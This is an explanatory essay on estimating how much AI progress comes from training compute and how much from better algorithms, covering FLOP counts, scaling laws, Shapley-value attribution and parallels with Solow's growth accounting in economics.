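# How much of AI progress comes from computing power and how much from better algorithms

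## What compute and algorithms each contribute to an AI system

Developers train a modern artificial intelligence system by feeding text, images or other data into a very large mathematical function and gradually adjusting its numerical settings until its outputs become useful. Training takes enormous amounts of computing power, and developers have used more and more of it since the early 2010s. Over the same period, researchers have found better designs, training procedures and data, so a given amount of computing power now produces a more capable system. Both changes have improved AI, and researchers have tried to estimate how much each contributed in a small number of quantitative studies, most of them published since 2020.

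How much each contributes matters partly because training runs have become so expensive that computing power may grow more slowly. Further gains would then depend more on better algorithms, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*. The balance also affects who can keep up with the leading developers, a concern Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) raise in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Chips are scarce and expensive, while a good method can spread to rivals with much smaller budgets.

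### Counting operations

A computer trains a model by doing arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of them in a training run is the run's training compute ("compute" for short). It is a count, like miles travelled, and not a speed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, describe two ways to estimate it. An estimator can start from the hardware and ask how many chips ran, for how long and how fast. Or the estimator can start from the model, which for a language model (a system trained to predict the next piece of a text) takes only two numbers. These are N, the number of parameters, or adjustable settings, and D, the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model reads during training. The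 rule is:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain where the 6 comes from in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the error and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as part of what is needed to relate each token to the ones before it.

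Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list the size and training data of several language models, and the rule turns these into compute:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

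Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, so the rule's estimate is about an eighth too low. That is close enough for comparing models whose compute differs by factors of ten or a thousand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts Grok 4, the largest training run in its summary of known runs, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 850 times Chinchilla's figure.

Compute is more practical than most other descriptions of a model because developers can estimate it before training. Partly for that reason, European legislators used it as a stand-in for capability. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". The usual count, however, covers only the run that produced the model. It leaves out earlier experiments and inference compute, the computing power that the finished model uses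 each time it answers a question.

### Error against compute

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and so carries the same information.

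Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. The formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. In theirs, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute, provided the developer divides it well between model size and data. Returns diminish steeply because the exponent is so small. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3.4 per cent, and multiplying it by ten cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute, if the curve held that far. Doubling only the model size or only the dataset also brings a small gain, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, puts at a few per cent of the loss.

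Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula with separate terms for the two ingredients:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because language is never fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget who enlarges the model has to train it on fewer tokens. For each budget, some combination of N and D gives the lowest loss, and plotting that loss for every budget gives the curve of error against compute.

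Bengio and colleagues call scaling laws empirical regularities and warn that they may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience. They also note that the laws predict technical measures like loss, which do not necessarily track how useful a model is to paying customers.

### How a better method moves the curve

Every scaling curve is specific to a model design, a training procedure and a body of data, and changing these changes the curve. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks because Hoffmann and colleagues made it four times smaller and trained it on more than four times as many tokens. The improvement came from knowing how to use the same compute better, which makes it a simple case of algorithmic progress.

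With a better algorithm, a developer can reach the same level of capability with less compute, or a higher level with the same compute. In its newsletter, Epoch AI describes this as a leftward shift of the curve on a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis.

Suppose an established method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reduce the loss to a certain level, and a new method needs half as much, 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. A developer who adopts it and still uses 10²⁴ FLOP will get a model that would have required 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method. That larger figure is the developer's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain. If the developer also quadruples training compute, effective compute rises to eight times its starting level, with a factor of four coming from compute and a factor of two from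 the method.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes better algorithms as multiplying compute, with the same net effect as a larger fleet of hardware. Faster chips and bigger budgets raise the actual number of operations, so their benefits count as compute in this accounting.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out how to calculate a compute-equivalent gain:

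1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute C and the new technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old method would have needed to reach that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is difficult because developers seldom train an outdated design at great expense just to measure its performance, so C′ often refers to a model that does not exist. Researchers can estimate it by extending a scaling law, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) suggests. Or they can use a lower bound, as Davidson and colleagues often did. For example, if a model with the new technique beats an existing model that used five times the compute without it, the gain is more than 5.

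The estimated gain from better algorithms also depends on what "the old method with more compute" means. Hernandez and Brown imagined a developer who takes the older models and adds compute, parameters, enough data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". If they had imagined a cleverer developer, the old method would look better and the estimated gain would be smaller.

A single number can describe the gain from a new method only if the method saves the same factor of compute for small models and large ones, so that its curve runs parallel to the old one on logarithmic scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For some algorithms the gain changes with scale, so a figure measured at one amount of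 compute holds only for that amount.

Gains can also be narrow. Davidson and colleagues stress that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Teaching a model to use a calculator may greatly raise its arithmetic scores but do little for anything else, whereas more training compute tends to help with all kinds of tasks.

### What counts as an algorithm

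Bengio and colleagues list three drivers of progress in frontier models, the most capable of their day: compute, algorithms and data. Most attempts to divide the credit use only compute and algorithms, and split data between them. They count the amount of data as compute, because every extra token adds operations (the D in 6ND), and its quality as part of algorithms. If a developer replaces raw web pages with carefully chosen text and gets a better model from the same number of operations, most studies count the gain as algorithmic progress.

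"Algorithmic progress", the usual term, covers much that a computer scientist would hesitate to call an algorithm, including better training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) lists high-quality textbook examples and the pruning of poor data among the improvements that let developers train on smaller datasets, alongside new model designs and training procedures. Mertens and colleagues likewise treat good datasets as part of a company's technology. Epoch AI's newsletter also counts better data, so it suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer and uses "software progress" instead.

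Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the definition even harder to apply. The small model may do very well for its own compute, but the usual count omits the compute used to train the larger model, so some of the apparent efficiency comes from compute used elsewhere. Epoch AI also points out that a developer cannot use distillation to get beyond the best model it already has, whereas a true doubling of compute would allow this.

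The boundary also depends on which stage of development a study covers. Ho and colleagues cover only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a language model learns from a mass of text. They leave out later techniques, such as teaching the model to reason step by step, which Davidson and colleagues study. Hernandez and Brown note that their estimates, which count operations, leave out engineering improvements such as keeping chips busier and using less precise arithmetic. Both can save time and money without reducing the number of operations.

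### Three things that researchers call progress

Some studies measure progress as a fall in prediction error, or loss. This measure suits long periods because loss changes smoothly and researchers can evaluate old and new language models on the same text. But few people have an intuition for how much better a model with 3 per cent lower loss is. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, the doubling of compute in the example above would lower loss by about that much, so the same improvement can look large in units of compute and tiny in units of loss.

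Others use scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Scores are closer to what users care about, but equal gains in score may not be equal improvements. Hernandez and Brown compare a rise in accuracy from 89 to 94 per cent with one from 94.99 to 99.99. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes a little under half of the errors and the second removes nearly all of them. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks, and developers can train a model to do well on a particular test without making it better at much else.

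Hernandez and Brown preferred to hold performance fixed and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. This gives the same unit for image recognition, translation and the game of Go. But the measurement can start only after someone has reached the chosen level, so it misses the advances that first made a new ability possible. Hernandez and Brown suspected that these advances were the larger part of algorithmic progress. The measure also gives only the speed of algorithmic progress. To estimate the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms, one has to compare that speed with the growth of compute over the same period.

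The choice of which models to compare can settle much of the answer in advance. This year's best model and the best one of three years ago usually use very different amounts of compute, so both compute and algorithms may have contributed to the improvement. When a small new model matches a large old one, it uses less compute, so the explanation has to be better methods and data. This second comparison matters most for the spread of AI because, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains, algorithmic efficiency determines how much compute a developer needs for a given level of performance.

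How much of AI progress is credited to compute and how much to algorithms depends on the period, the measure of progress, the models compared, and what the researcher counts as an algorithm. Even when all of these are fixed, two people can calculate different shares from the same data, because some gains appear only when compute and algorithms improve together, and there is more than one defensible rule for dividing those gains. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a common choice.

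## How a share of progress is calculated

Credit for AI progress is hard to divide between compute and algorithms because their effects multiply. If a farmer makes a rectangular field both longer and wider, the field gains a corner that neither change would have added alone, and no measurement can show whether that corner belongs to the length or the width. Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so dividing a model's improvement between the two raises the same problem.

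### One fall in error, several shares

Suppose that a model's error L follows the formula

L = 10·(C·A)^(−0.1)

where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, both measured relative to some starting date. Over the following years compute grows from 1 to 10⁶ and algorithmic efficiency from 1 to 10⁴. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 10¹⁰, and the error falls from 10 to 1. The formula also gives the error for two models that nobody built, one with the new compute and the old algorithms and one with the old compute and the new algorithms:

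| | Old algorithms (A = 1) | New algorithms (A = 10⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute (C = 1) | 10 | 3.98 |
| New compute (C = 10⁶) | 2.51 | 1 |

If compute is counted first, it lowers the error from 10 to 2.51, which is 7.49 of the 9 points, or 83 per cent of the fall. If algorithms are counted first, they lower the error to 3.98, and compute removes only the last 2.98 points, or 33 per cent. Whichever factor is counted first gets the larger share, because the curve flattens and so early improvements remove more error than later ones. Both factors grew at the same time, so the historical record can't be used to choose the order.

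One way out is to average the two orders, which gives compute 58 per cent. This is its Shapley value.

Another way is to work in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: log(C·A) = log C + log A. Compute grew by a factor of 10⁶ and algorithms improved by a factor of 10⁴, so compute's log share is 6/(6 + 4), or 60 per cent, whichever is counted first. Ho and colleagues used this calculation for a rough picture of language models, where their estimates of a million-fold growth in compute and a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms give compute a log share of 58 per cent.

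How much the order matters depends on how far the error falls. If it fell more slowly, with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.1, compute would account for 73 per cent of the progress if introduced first and 46 per cent if introduced last. The average, a little under 60 per cent, hardly changes.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. To apply it here, treat each factor as a member of the team. Let v(S) be the improvement that results when only the factors in the set S take their new values, so that v(C) is the improvement from compute alone and v(C, A) is the whole improvement. With two factors, compute's share of the improvement is

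φ(C) = ½·v(C) + ½·[v(C, A) − v(A)]

In the example this is half of 7.49 plus half of 2.98, or about 5.2 of the 9 points.

With data (D) as a third factor there are six possible orders. Compute comes first in two of them and last in two. In one of the remaining orders it follows algorithms alone, and in the other it follows data alone. The formula weights each case by how often it occurs:

φ(C) = ⅓·v(C) + ⅙·[v(C, A) − v(A)] + ⅙·[v(C, D) − v(D)] + ⅓·[v(C, A, D) − v(A, D)]

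The same formula gives the shares of algorithms and data when the letters are exchanged. Each added factor doubles the number of combinations to evaluate, so exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about ten factors, according to *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (Bell, Devanathan and Boyd, 2024). Studies of AI progress rarely use more than four factors.

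Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the properties that *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole improvement. Symmetry means that two factors get equal credit if they make the same difference to every combination. A factor that never makes any difference gets no credit. Linearity means that a factor's credit for the sum of two performance measures equals its credit for one plus its credit for the other.

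Economists use the rule for much the same purpose. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) used it to build a general method for dividing up measures such as income inequality. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied it to AI progress because the paper's fitted formula was nonlinear and gave different shares depending on the order in which the factors were considered.

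### The interaction term

The disputed corner of the field is the interaction, which is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two separate ones:

I = v(C, A) − v(C) − v(A)

In the example it is 9 − 7.49 − 6.02, or about −4.5 points. It is negative because the separate gains overlap: much of the error that compute could remove is error that algorithms could also remove. The two-factor Shapley formula is the same as

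φ(C) = v(C) + ½·I and φ(A) = v(A) + ½·I

so each factor gives up 2.25 points. Compute ends with about 5.2 and algorithms with about 3.8.

The even split follows from symmetry, which is a convention about fairness rather than a finding about how AI systems improve. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one input has no effect by itself and matters only when multiplied by another, yet receives half of the product term. A training method that did nothing for small models and a great deal for large ones would likewise get half of the joint gain. One could argue that the method deserves all of that gain, since the compute was useless for this purpose without it, or that the compute deserves all of it for the opposite reason.

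Another possible rule splits the overlap in proportion to what each factor achieves alone, which would give compute 55 per cent of the fall in error instead of 58. Its shares also add up to the whole, and it treats equal factors equally and gives nothing to a factor that has no effect. It lacks only linearity, the hardest of the four properties to defend as fair.

### The unit of progress

Changing the unit can affect the shares more than changing the rule. The next table divides the same progress in four units. It treats L as a language model's loss, so the model's perplexity is *e* raised to the power L.

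| Unit of progress | Compute first | Compute last | Shapley value for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 83% | 33% | 58% |
| Logarithm of loss or of effective compute | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Perplexity | almost 100% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Effective compute, as a plain multiple | 0.01% | almost 100% | 50% |

Perplexity falls from about 22,000 to below 3, and either factor alone brings it below 60. Whichever factor is counted first is therefore credited with nearly all of the drop, and averaging over the two orders gives each factor about half, almost regardless of how much each one grew. Measuring progress as a plain multiple of effective compute also gives about half, because nearly the whole gain comes from the interaction between the two factors and is split evenly. An even split between compute and algorithms can thus result from the choice of unit. Ho and colleagues applied Shapley values to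 predicted perplexity, but over the much narrower range that real models cover.

Benchmark scores cause a different problem because they cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent. Researchers often convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, and a percentage point counts for more near 0 or 100 per cent, where it is harder to gain.

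Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds, close to the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimate for compute on one benchmark. Over the ten tenfold increases in the example, a model that starts at −4 (1.8 per cent right) ends at +4 (98.2 per cent right). Compute's share of the gain is 60 per cent in log-odds, because each tenfold increase adds the same amount, but 70 per cent in percentage points. Counting compute or algorithms first gives the same result here, because the numbers happen to be symmetrical around the middle of the scale, so the gap between 60 and 70 comes entirely from the unit.

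Mertens and colleagues divide changes in log-odds because, they argue, dividing changes in raw scores would treat a curved relation as straight and bias the result. The choice does not always matter much. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their image-recognition analysis in log-odds, most shares moved by a percentage point or two.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) studies consultants, data analysts and managers working with AI, and measures progress by how much less time they need for a task. It attributes 56 per cent of the reduction to compute and the other 44 per cent to algorithmic progress. The study gets the second figure by estimating the total improvement over time and subtracting the part it can link to compute. The 44 per cent therefore includes the effect of users learning to work with the models, which a study of prediction error would not measure.

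### The models at each end

The share also depends on which two models are compared. Using a single fitted formula, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute anywhere from 25 to 71 per cent of the improvement to algorithms across different pairs of image classifiers. This variation is expected because compute and algorithms do not grow in fixed proportion.

Suppose the growth in the worked example came in two stages. In the first, compute grew by a factor of 10² and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 10³. In the second, compute grew by a factor of 10⁴ and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 10. Compute's log share is 40 per cent in the first stage and 80 per cent in the second. The two stages have equal weight because each multiplied effective compute by 10⁵, so compute's share for the whole period is the simple average, 60 per cent.

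Shapley values for raw error do not add up over time in this way. Compute gets about 41 per cent of the fall in the first stage and 79 per cent in the second. The first stage accounts for 6.8 of the 9 points, so adding up compute's points from both stages gives it 50 per cent overall, whereas a direct comparison of the first and last models gave 58 per cent. The two calculations use the same formula and history, and differ only in whether the researcher splits that history at the middle model.

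The calculated share also depends on the level of performance chosen as the endpoint. In the worked example, the old algorithms could reach any error above zero with enough compute, but real methods may not be able to. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match the best recent ones, so a study with a very demanding target will attribute almost all of the progress to algorithms.

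### Data as a third factor

A language model's training compute is about 6ND, where N is model size and D is the amount of training data, so a study can treat compute as one factor or split it into two. Suppose that in the worked example model size and data each grew by a factor of 10³, which together make up the 10⁶ growth in compute. Algorithms get 42 per cent of the progress when compute is one factor, but 39 per cent when it is split, with model size and data getting about 30 per cent each. The share for algorithms falls even though the models are the same, because compute now has two places in the order in which factors are added. Algorithms are therefore more often added after some of the error has gone.

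An extension by the game theorist Guillermo Owen prevents this by letting several factors enter together as a group. Compute as a whole would then keep its 58 per cent, which the rule would divide between model size and data.

The choice of categories can change the impression a result gives. For one pair of image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 42 per cent of the improvement to algorithms, 44 per cent to compute and 15 per cent to the amount of data. Compute and algorithms are almost level in this split, but if larger datasets are counted as part of scaling, scaling has a clear lead, with about 59 per cent.

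### Gains that depend on scale

Log shares are the same whether the gain from compute or the gain from algorithms is counted first, but only if the two affect performance solely through their product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this condition as scale-free algorithmic progress. Without it, researchers can use a scaling law to estimate how performance responds to compute, but not how it responds to better algorithms.

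Suppose instead that the new algorithms in the example multiply effective compute by 10 when C = 1 and by 10⁴ when C = 10⁶. The starting and final models are the same as before, and effective compute still grows by a factor of 10¹⁰ in total. If compute comes first, it supplies a factor of 10⁶ and algorithms supply 10⁴. If algorithms come first, they supply only a factor of 10, because they help less at small scale, and compute supplies 10⁹. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is therefore 60 per cent or 90 per cent depending on the order, and its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 75 per cent.

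The interaction, which taking logarithms had removed, now accounts for three factors of ten. A researcher who measured the new algorithms only on large models would report a log share of 60 per cent for compute, with no sign that anything was missing. Gundlach and colleagues found experimental evidence that the move to the transformer, the most important change in language-model design of the 2010s, interacts with compute in this way.

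### Dividing variation among many models

The calculations so far divide up the change in performance between two models. Some studies instead divide up the variation in performance across a collection of models, but describe the result in similar words.

These studies begin with a regression that predicts each model's score from its compute, release date and other characteristics. R² is the fraction of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for. To divide R² among these factors, a researcher runs the regression with every combination of them and uses the resulting R² values as v(S) in the Shapley formula. Because a regression with no factors has an R² of zero, the shares add up to the R² of the full regression, and the rest of the variation remains unexplained.

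In a regression, the order in which factors are added matters if they are correlated, even if the model is a plain sum with no interaction, because correlated factors carry some of the same information. Bell and colleagues give an example with three invented factors, one of which raises R² by 0.81 when it enters first but by only 0.23 when it enters after a strongly correlated factor. With uncorrelated factors, every order gives the same answer.

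Compute and release date are correlated because newer models have generally used more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies this as the main weakness of using a simple regression to separate their effects. The problem also affects studies that divide the change between two models, if they use a regression to estimate how quickly algorithms improved. A Shapley value can divide the overlap evenly, but it cannot supply the missing information about how much each factor contributed.

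Even without correlation, a share of variation differs from a share of change because variation depends on squared differences. If log C and log A were independent across a group of models, with standard deviations in the ratio 6 to 4, compute would account for 36/(36 + 16), or 69 per cent, of the explained variation. If log C and log A instead increased in the ratio 6 to 4, compute's log share of the change would be 60 per cent. The share of variation also depends on which models are included. Among models trained with identical compute, compute explains none of the variation, even if more compute would have greatly improved them.

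Mertens and colleagues calculate both quantities from one regression. Compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores across their 809 models. But growth in compute accounts for more than the whole improvement between an early leading model and a later one, because the later model scored lower than the regression predicts for its compute, date and developer. The 32 per cent doesn't measure compute's share of AI progress, because most of the models were never near the frontier.

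### What would have happened without more compute

Compute's share of past progress is not a forecast of how much progress would be lost if compute stopped growing. In the worked example, algorithms alone would have brought the error down to 3.98. Without the growth in compute, 33 per cent of the fall in error would have been missing, which is also compute's share when it is introduced last. Measured in logarithms, 60 per cent would have been missing. Both figures assume that researchers would have found the same algorithms without the extra compute.

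They might not have. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and that takes compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a model of the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a software task AI agents can complete half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on C·A, and algorithms improve according to

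dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant λ sets how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If training compute C and experimental compute E grow at the same rate, the growth rate of A·C is then proportional to that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

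The log share in such a world could still be 60 per cent. The worked example fits if λ/β is two-thirds, so that algorithms gain four factors of ten while compute gains six. Suppose now that compute had grown at half the rate and gained only three. The final error depends on what drives the algorithms:

| What drives algorithmic progress | Growth in C | Growth in A | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
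| Nothing related to compute | 10³ | 10⁴ | 2.0 |
| Compute and researchers' labour equally | 10³ | 10³ | 2.5 |
| Compute alone | 10³ | 10² | 3.2 |

If compute stopped growing, algorithms in Whitfill and colleagues' model would still improve, but at a rate that fell towards zero. All sustained progress in the model therefore depends on growth in compute, although a calculation of shares of past progress would attribute 60 per cent to compute.

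This conclusion depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only effective input to research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable, and in an appendix they add researchers' labour as an input, which would keep some progress going after compute stopped growing. They also compare models of different sizes within two families and find that the time horizon rises with compute roughly as a power law. That supports the link between effective compute and the time horizon, but it does not test whether algorithms depend on experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) casts doubt on the assumption, because its analysis suggests that only very tight limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

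The log share equals the counterfactual loss, measured in logarithms, only when algorithmic gains are the same at every scale and neither factor affects the growth of the other. With the scale-dependent algorithms described above, freezing compute at its starting level would eliminate 90 per cent of the progress, even if researchers still made all the same discoveries at the same times.

The gains from more compute can also depend on better algorithms. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively. If so, some of the progress credited to compute would not have happened without a better algorithm. Removing compute growth might then eliminate 80 per cent of the progress, and removing algorithmic progress might eliminate 70 per cent. Unlike shares, these counterfactual losses do not have to add up to 100 per cent.

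## Growth accounting in economics as a model for AI

A country's output grows because it has more workers and machines and because it uses them better, and both usually happen at once. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow published a way to separate the two effects. Much of the research on AI progress follows the same procedure, with compute in place of workers and machines.

### Solow's method

Solow's paper, *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, treats a national economy as if it were one large factory. In the version that most textbooks use, output is

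Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is hours of labour and A is the level of productivity. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital: 1 per cent more capital raises output by about a per cent. The two exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Economists call this constant returns to scale.

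Taking logarithms, and then the rate of change of each term, gives an equation in growth rates, written here as g:

log Y = log A + a·log K + (1−a)·log L

g_Y = g_A + a·g_K + (1−a)·g_L

Statisticians can measure everything in the second line except g_A, so they solve for it:

g_A = g_Y − a·g_K − (1−a)·g_L

Suppose a is one-third and in some year output grows by 4 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1.5 per cent. Capital contributes one percentage point of the output growth and labour another. The remaining two points, known as the Solow residual, are the growth of A, which economists call total factor productivity.

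The weight a comes from data on incomes. In the formula, one more unit of capital raises output by aY/K. If the owners of capital earn that amount on every unit, their total income is aY, so a is capital's share of national income. According to *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a university handout, this step assumes that every input earns what its last unit adds to output, as it would under perfect competition, and that returns to scale are constant.

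Solow applied the method to the private non-farm US economy from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour rose from $0.623 to $1.275 in constant prices, and productivity (A) rose by a factor of 1.809. With the capital of 1949 but the productivity of 1909, output per hour would have been $0.705 (1.275 / 1.809). More capital therefore explained about 8 cents of the 65-cent increase, and Solow attributed the other seven-eighths to technical change.

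This split counts capital first and productivity second, which gives productivity 87 per cent of the increase. If productivity is counted first, it raises output per hour to $1.13 and its share is 77 per cent. Measured in logs, its share is 83 per cent. The order matters less here than in the examples of AI progress because output per hour only doubled.

### Capability as algorithms times compute

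*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the equivalent model for AI:

capability = A·T

T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Scaling laws show how capability would have grown with compute if algorithms had stayed the same, and researchers attribute any further improvement to A. The growth rate of A, g_A, is the growth rate of capability minus that of T. If capability grows fifteenfold while compute grows fivefold, A must have tripled.

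T needs no exponent because capability in this model is effective compute. Researchers who measure progress in another unit have to estimate a weight for compute, as Solow did for capital.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* shows how much can depend on that weight. Across 13 language models, professionals' task times fell by about 8.3 per cent for each year of model progress. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a fall of about 6 per cent, and compute was growing roughly sixfold a year, so compute accounted for 4.8 points of the annual fall. The paper calls the remaining 3.5 points "the Solow residual of AI production".

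The estimate for compute was too imprecise to support a firm split. Its p-value was about 0.31, so even if compute made no difference, an effect at least this large would turn up by chance in almost a third of such experiments. The usual 95 per cent range would run from below zero to more than the whole 8.3 points. The regression also replaced release date with compute instead of including both, so the weight on compute probably includes some of the benefit of newer algorithms.

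In the equation capability = A·T, T is compute and A is whatever number makes the equation true, so no historical record could contradict it. The equation becomes testable only with the added assumption that A would have been the same with a different amount of compute. Experiments with old and new algorithms suggest that A would have been different.

### What ends up in the residual

Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for "any kind of shift in the production function", including a better-educated workforce. Abramovitz had been more cautious about a similar result in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (1956). Between the 1870s and the years around 1950, American output per head roughly quadrupled. Capital per head tripled but hours worked per head fell slightly, and an index combining the two rose by only 14 per cent. Productivity therefore accounted for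 nearly all of the growth. Economists knew little about what caused productivity to rise, so Abramovitz called its apparent importance "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

Part of the result came from how statisticians counted inputs. They treated an hour of work by a teenager the same as an hour by an experienced adult, although teenagers were a shrinking part of the workforce. They also didn't count spending on health, education and research as investment, even though it raised future output. Such omissions understate the growth of inputs and overstate the growth of productivity. Modern accounts correct for some of them. For example, RAND, an American research organisation, separates improvements in the quality of labour from total factor productivity.

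Economists long disputed how much of the residual would disappear with better measurement. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, corrected the measures of labour and capital and found that growth in inputs explained almost all of America's postwar growth. Edward Denison disagreed and continued to attribute a substantial part of it to productivity. Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, later accepted that measurement errors could not explain the residual away. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, wrote that economists had still not agreed on the relative importance of capital and technology.

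Algorithmic efficiency is also calculated as a residual, so it has the same weakness. Training data is the closest counterpart to education, because developers pay for it and it raises what they get from each unit of computing power. T counts only arithmetic operations, so a company that spends heavily on expert-written examples will appear to have found a better algorithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so a correction like Jorgenson and Griliches's is impossible for now.

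Distillation also hides an input, the compute that went into the larger model. If a distilled model trained with 10²³ FLOP performs as well as an older design trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, A appears to have risen tenfold. Researchers have to judge how much of the larger model's compute to include, because one large model can be used to train many small ones.

Tuning a model to a benchmark inflates measured output, and the residual includes the excess. A reader raised this objection in the comments on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an online post about how fast the compute needed to match older models is falling. The reader added that test questions increasingly leak into training data. Both effects would make algorithmic progress look faster than it is.

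Errors in T can make the estimate of A too high or too low. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, and came out only a month later. If these figures are right, A was about five times higher for GPT-5. If GPT-5 used twice the estimated compute, the ratio would be 2.5. Developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, so errors of this size are plausible. An error of a factor of two matters little over a decade in which A grows a thousandfold, but if A triples in a year, the same error could make it seem to have grown by a factor of 1.5 or 6.

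### Investment that follows productivity

Even if statisticians measured every input perfectly, Solow's formula would attribute to capital some growth that better technology caused. When productivity rises, each machine earns more, so firms buy more machines, and the formula counts the output from those machines as capital's contribution. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* explains that Solow's model took the growth of A as given from outside. The model has no way to trace the effects of A on investment.

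Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare pressed this point in *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics* (1997). They rearranged the production function so that capital appears only in proportion to output. In the notation used here, output per worker is

Y/L = A^(1/(1−a))·(K/Y)^(a/(1−a))

If a is one-third, the exponents are 1.5 and 0.5. If A grows by 1 per cent a year and capital keeps pace with output, K/Y stays constant and output per worker grows by 1.5 per cent. Solow's accounting attributes 1 percentage point of that growth to productivity and half a point to capital. The rearranged version attributes all 1.5 points to productivity, because capital per worker would not have grown without the productivity growth.

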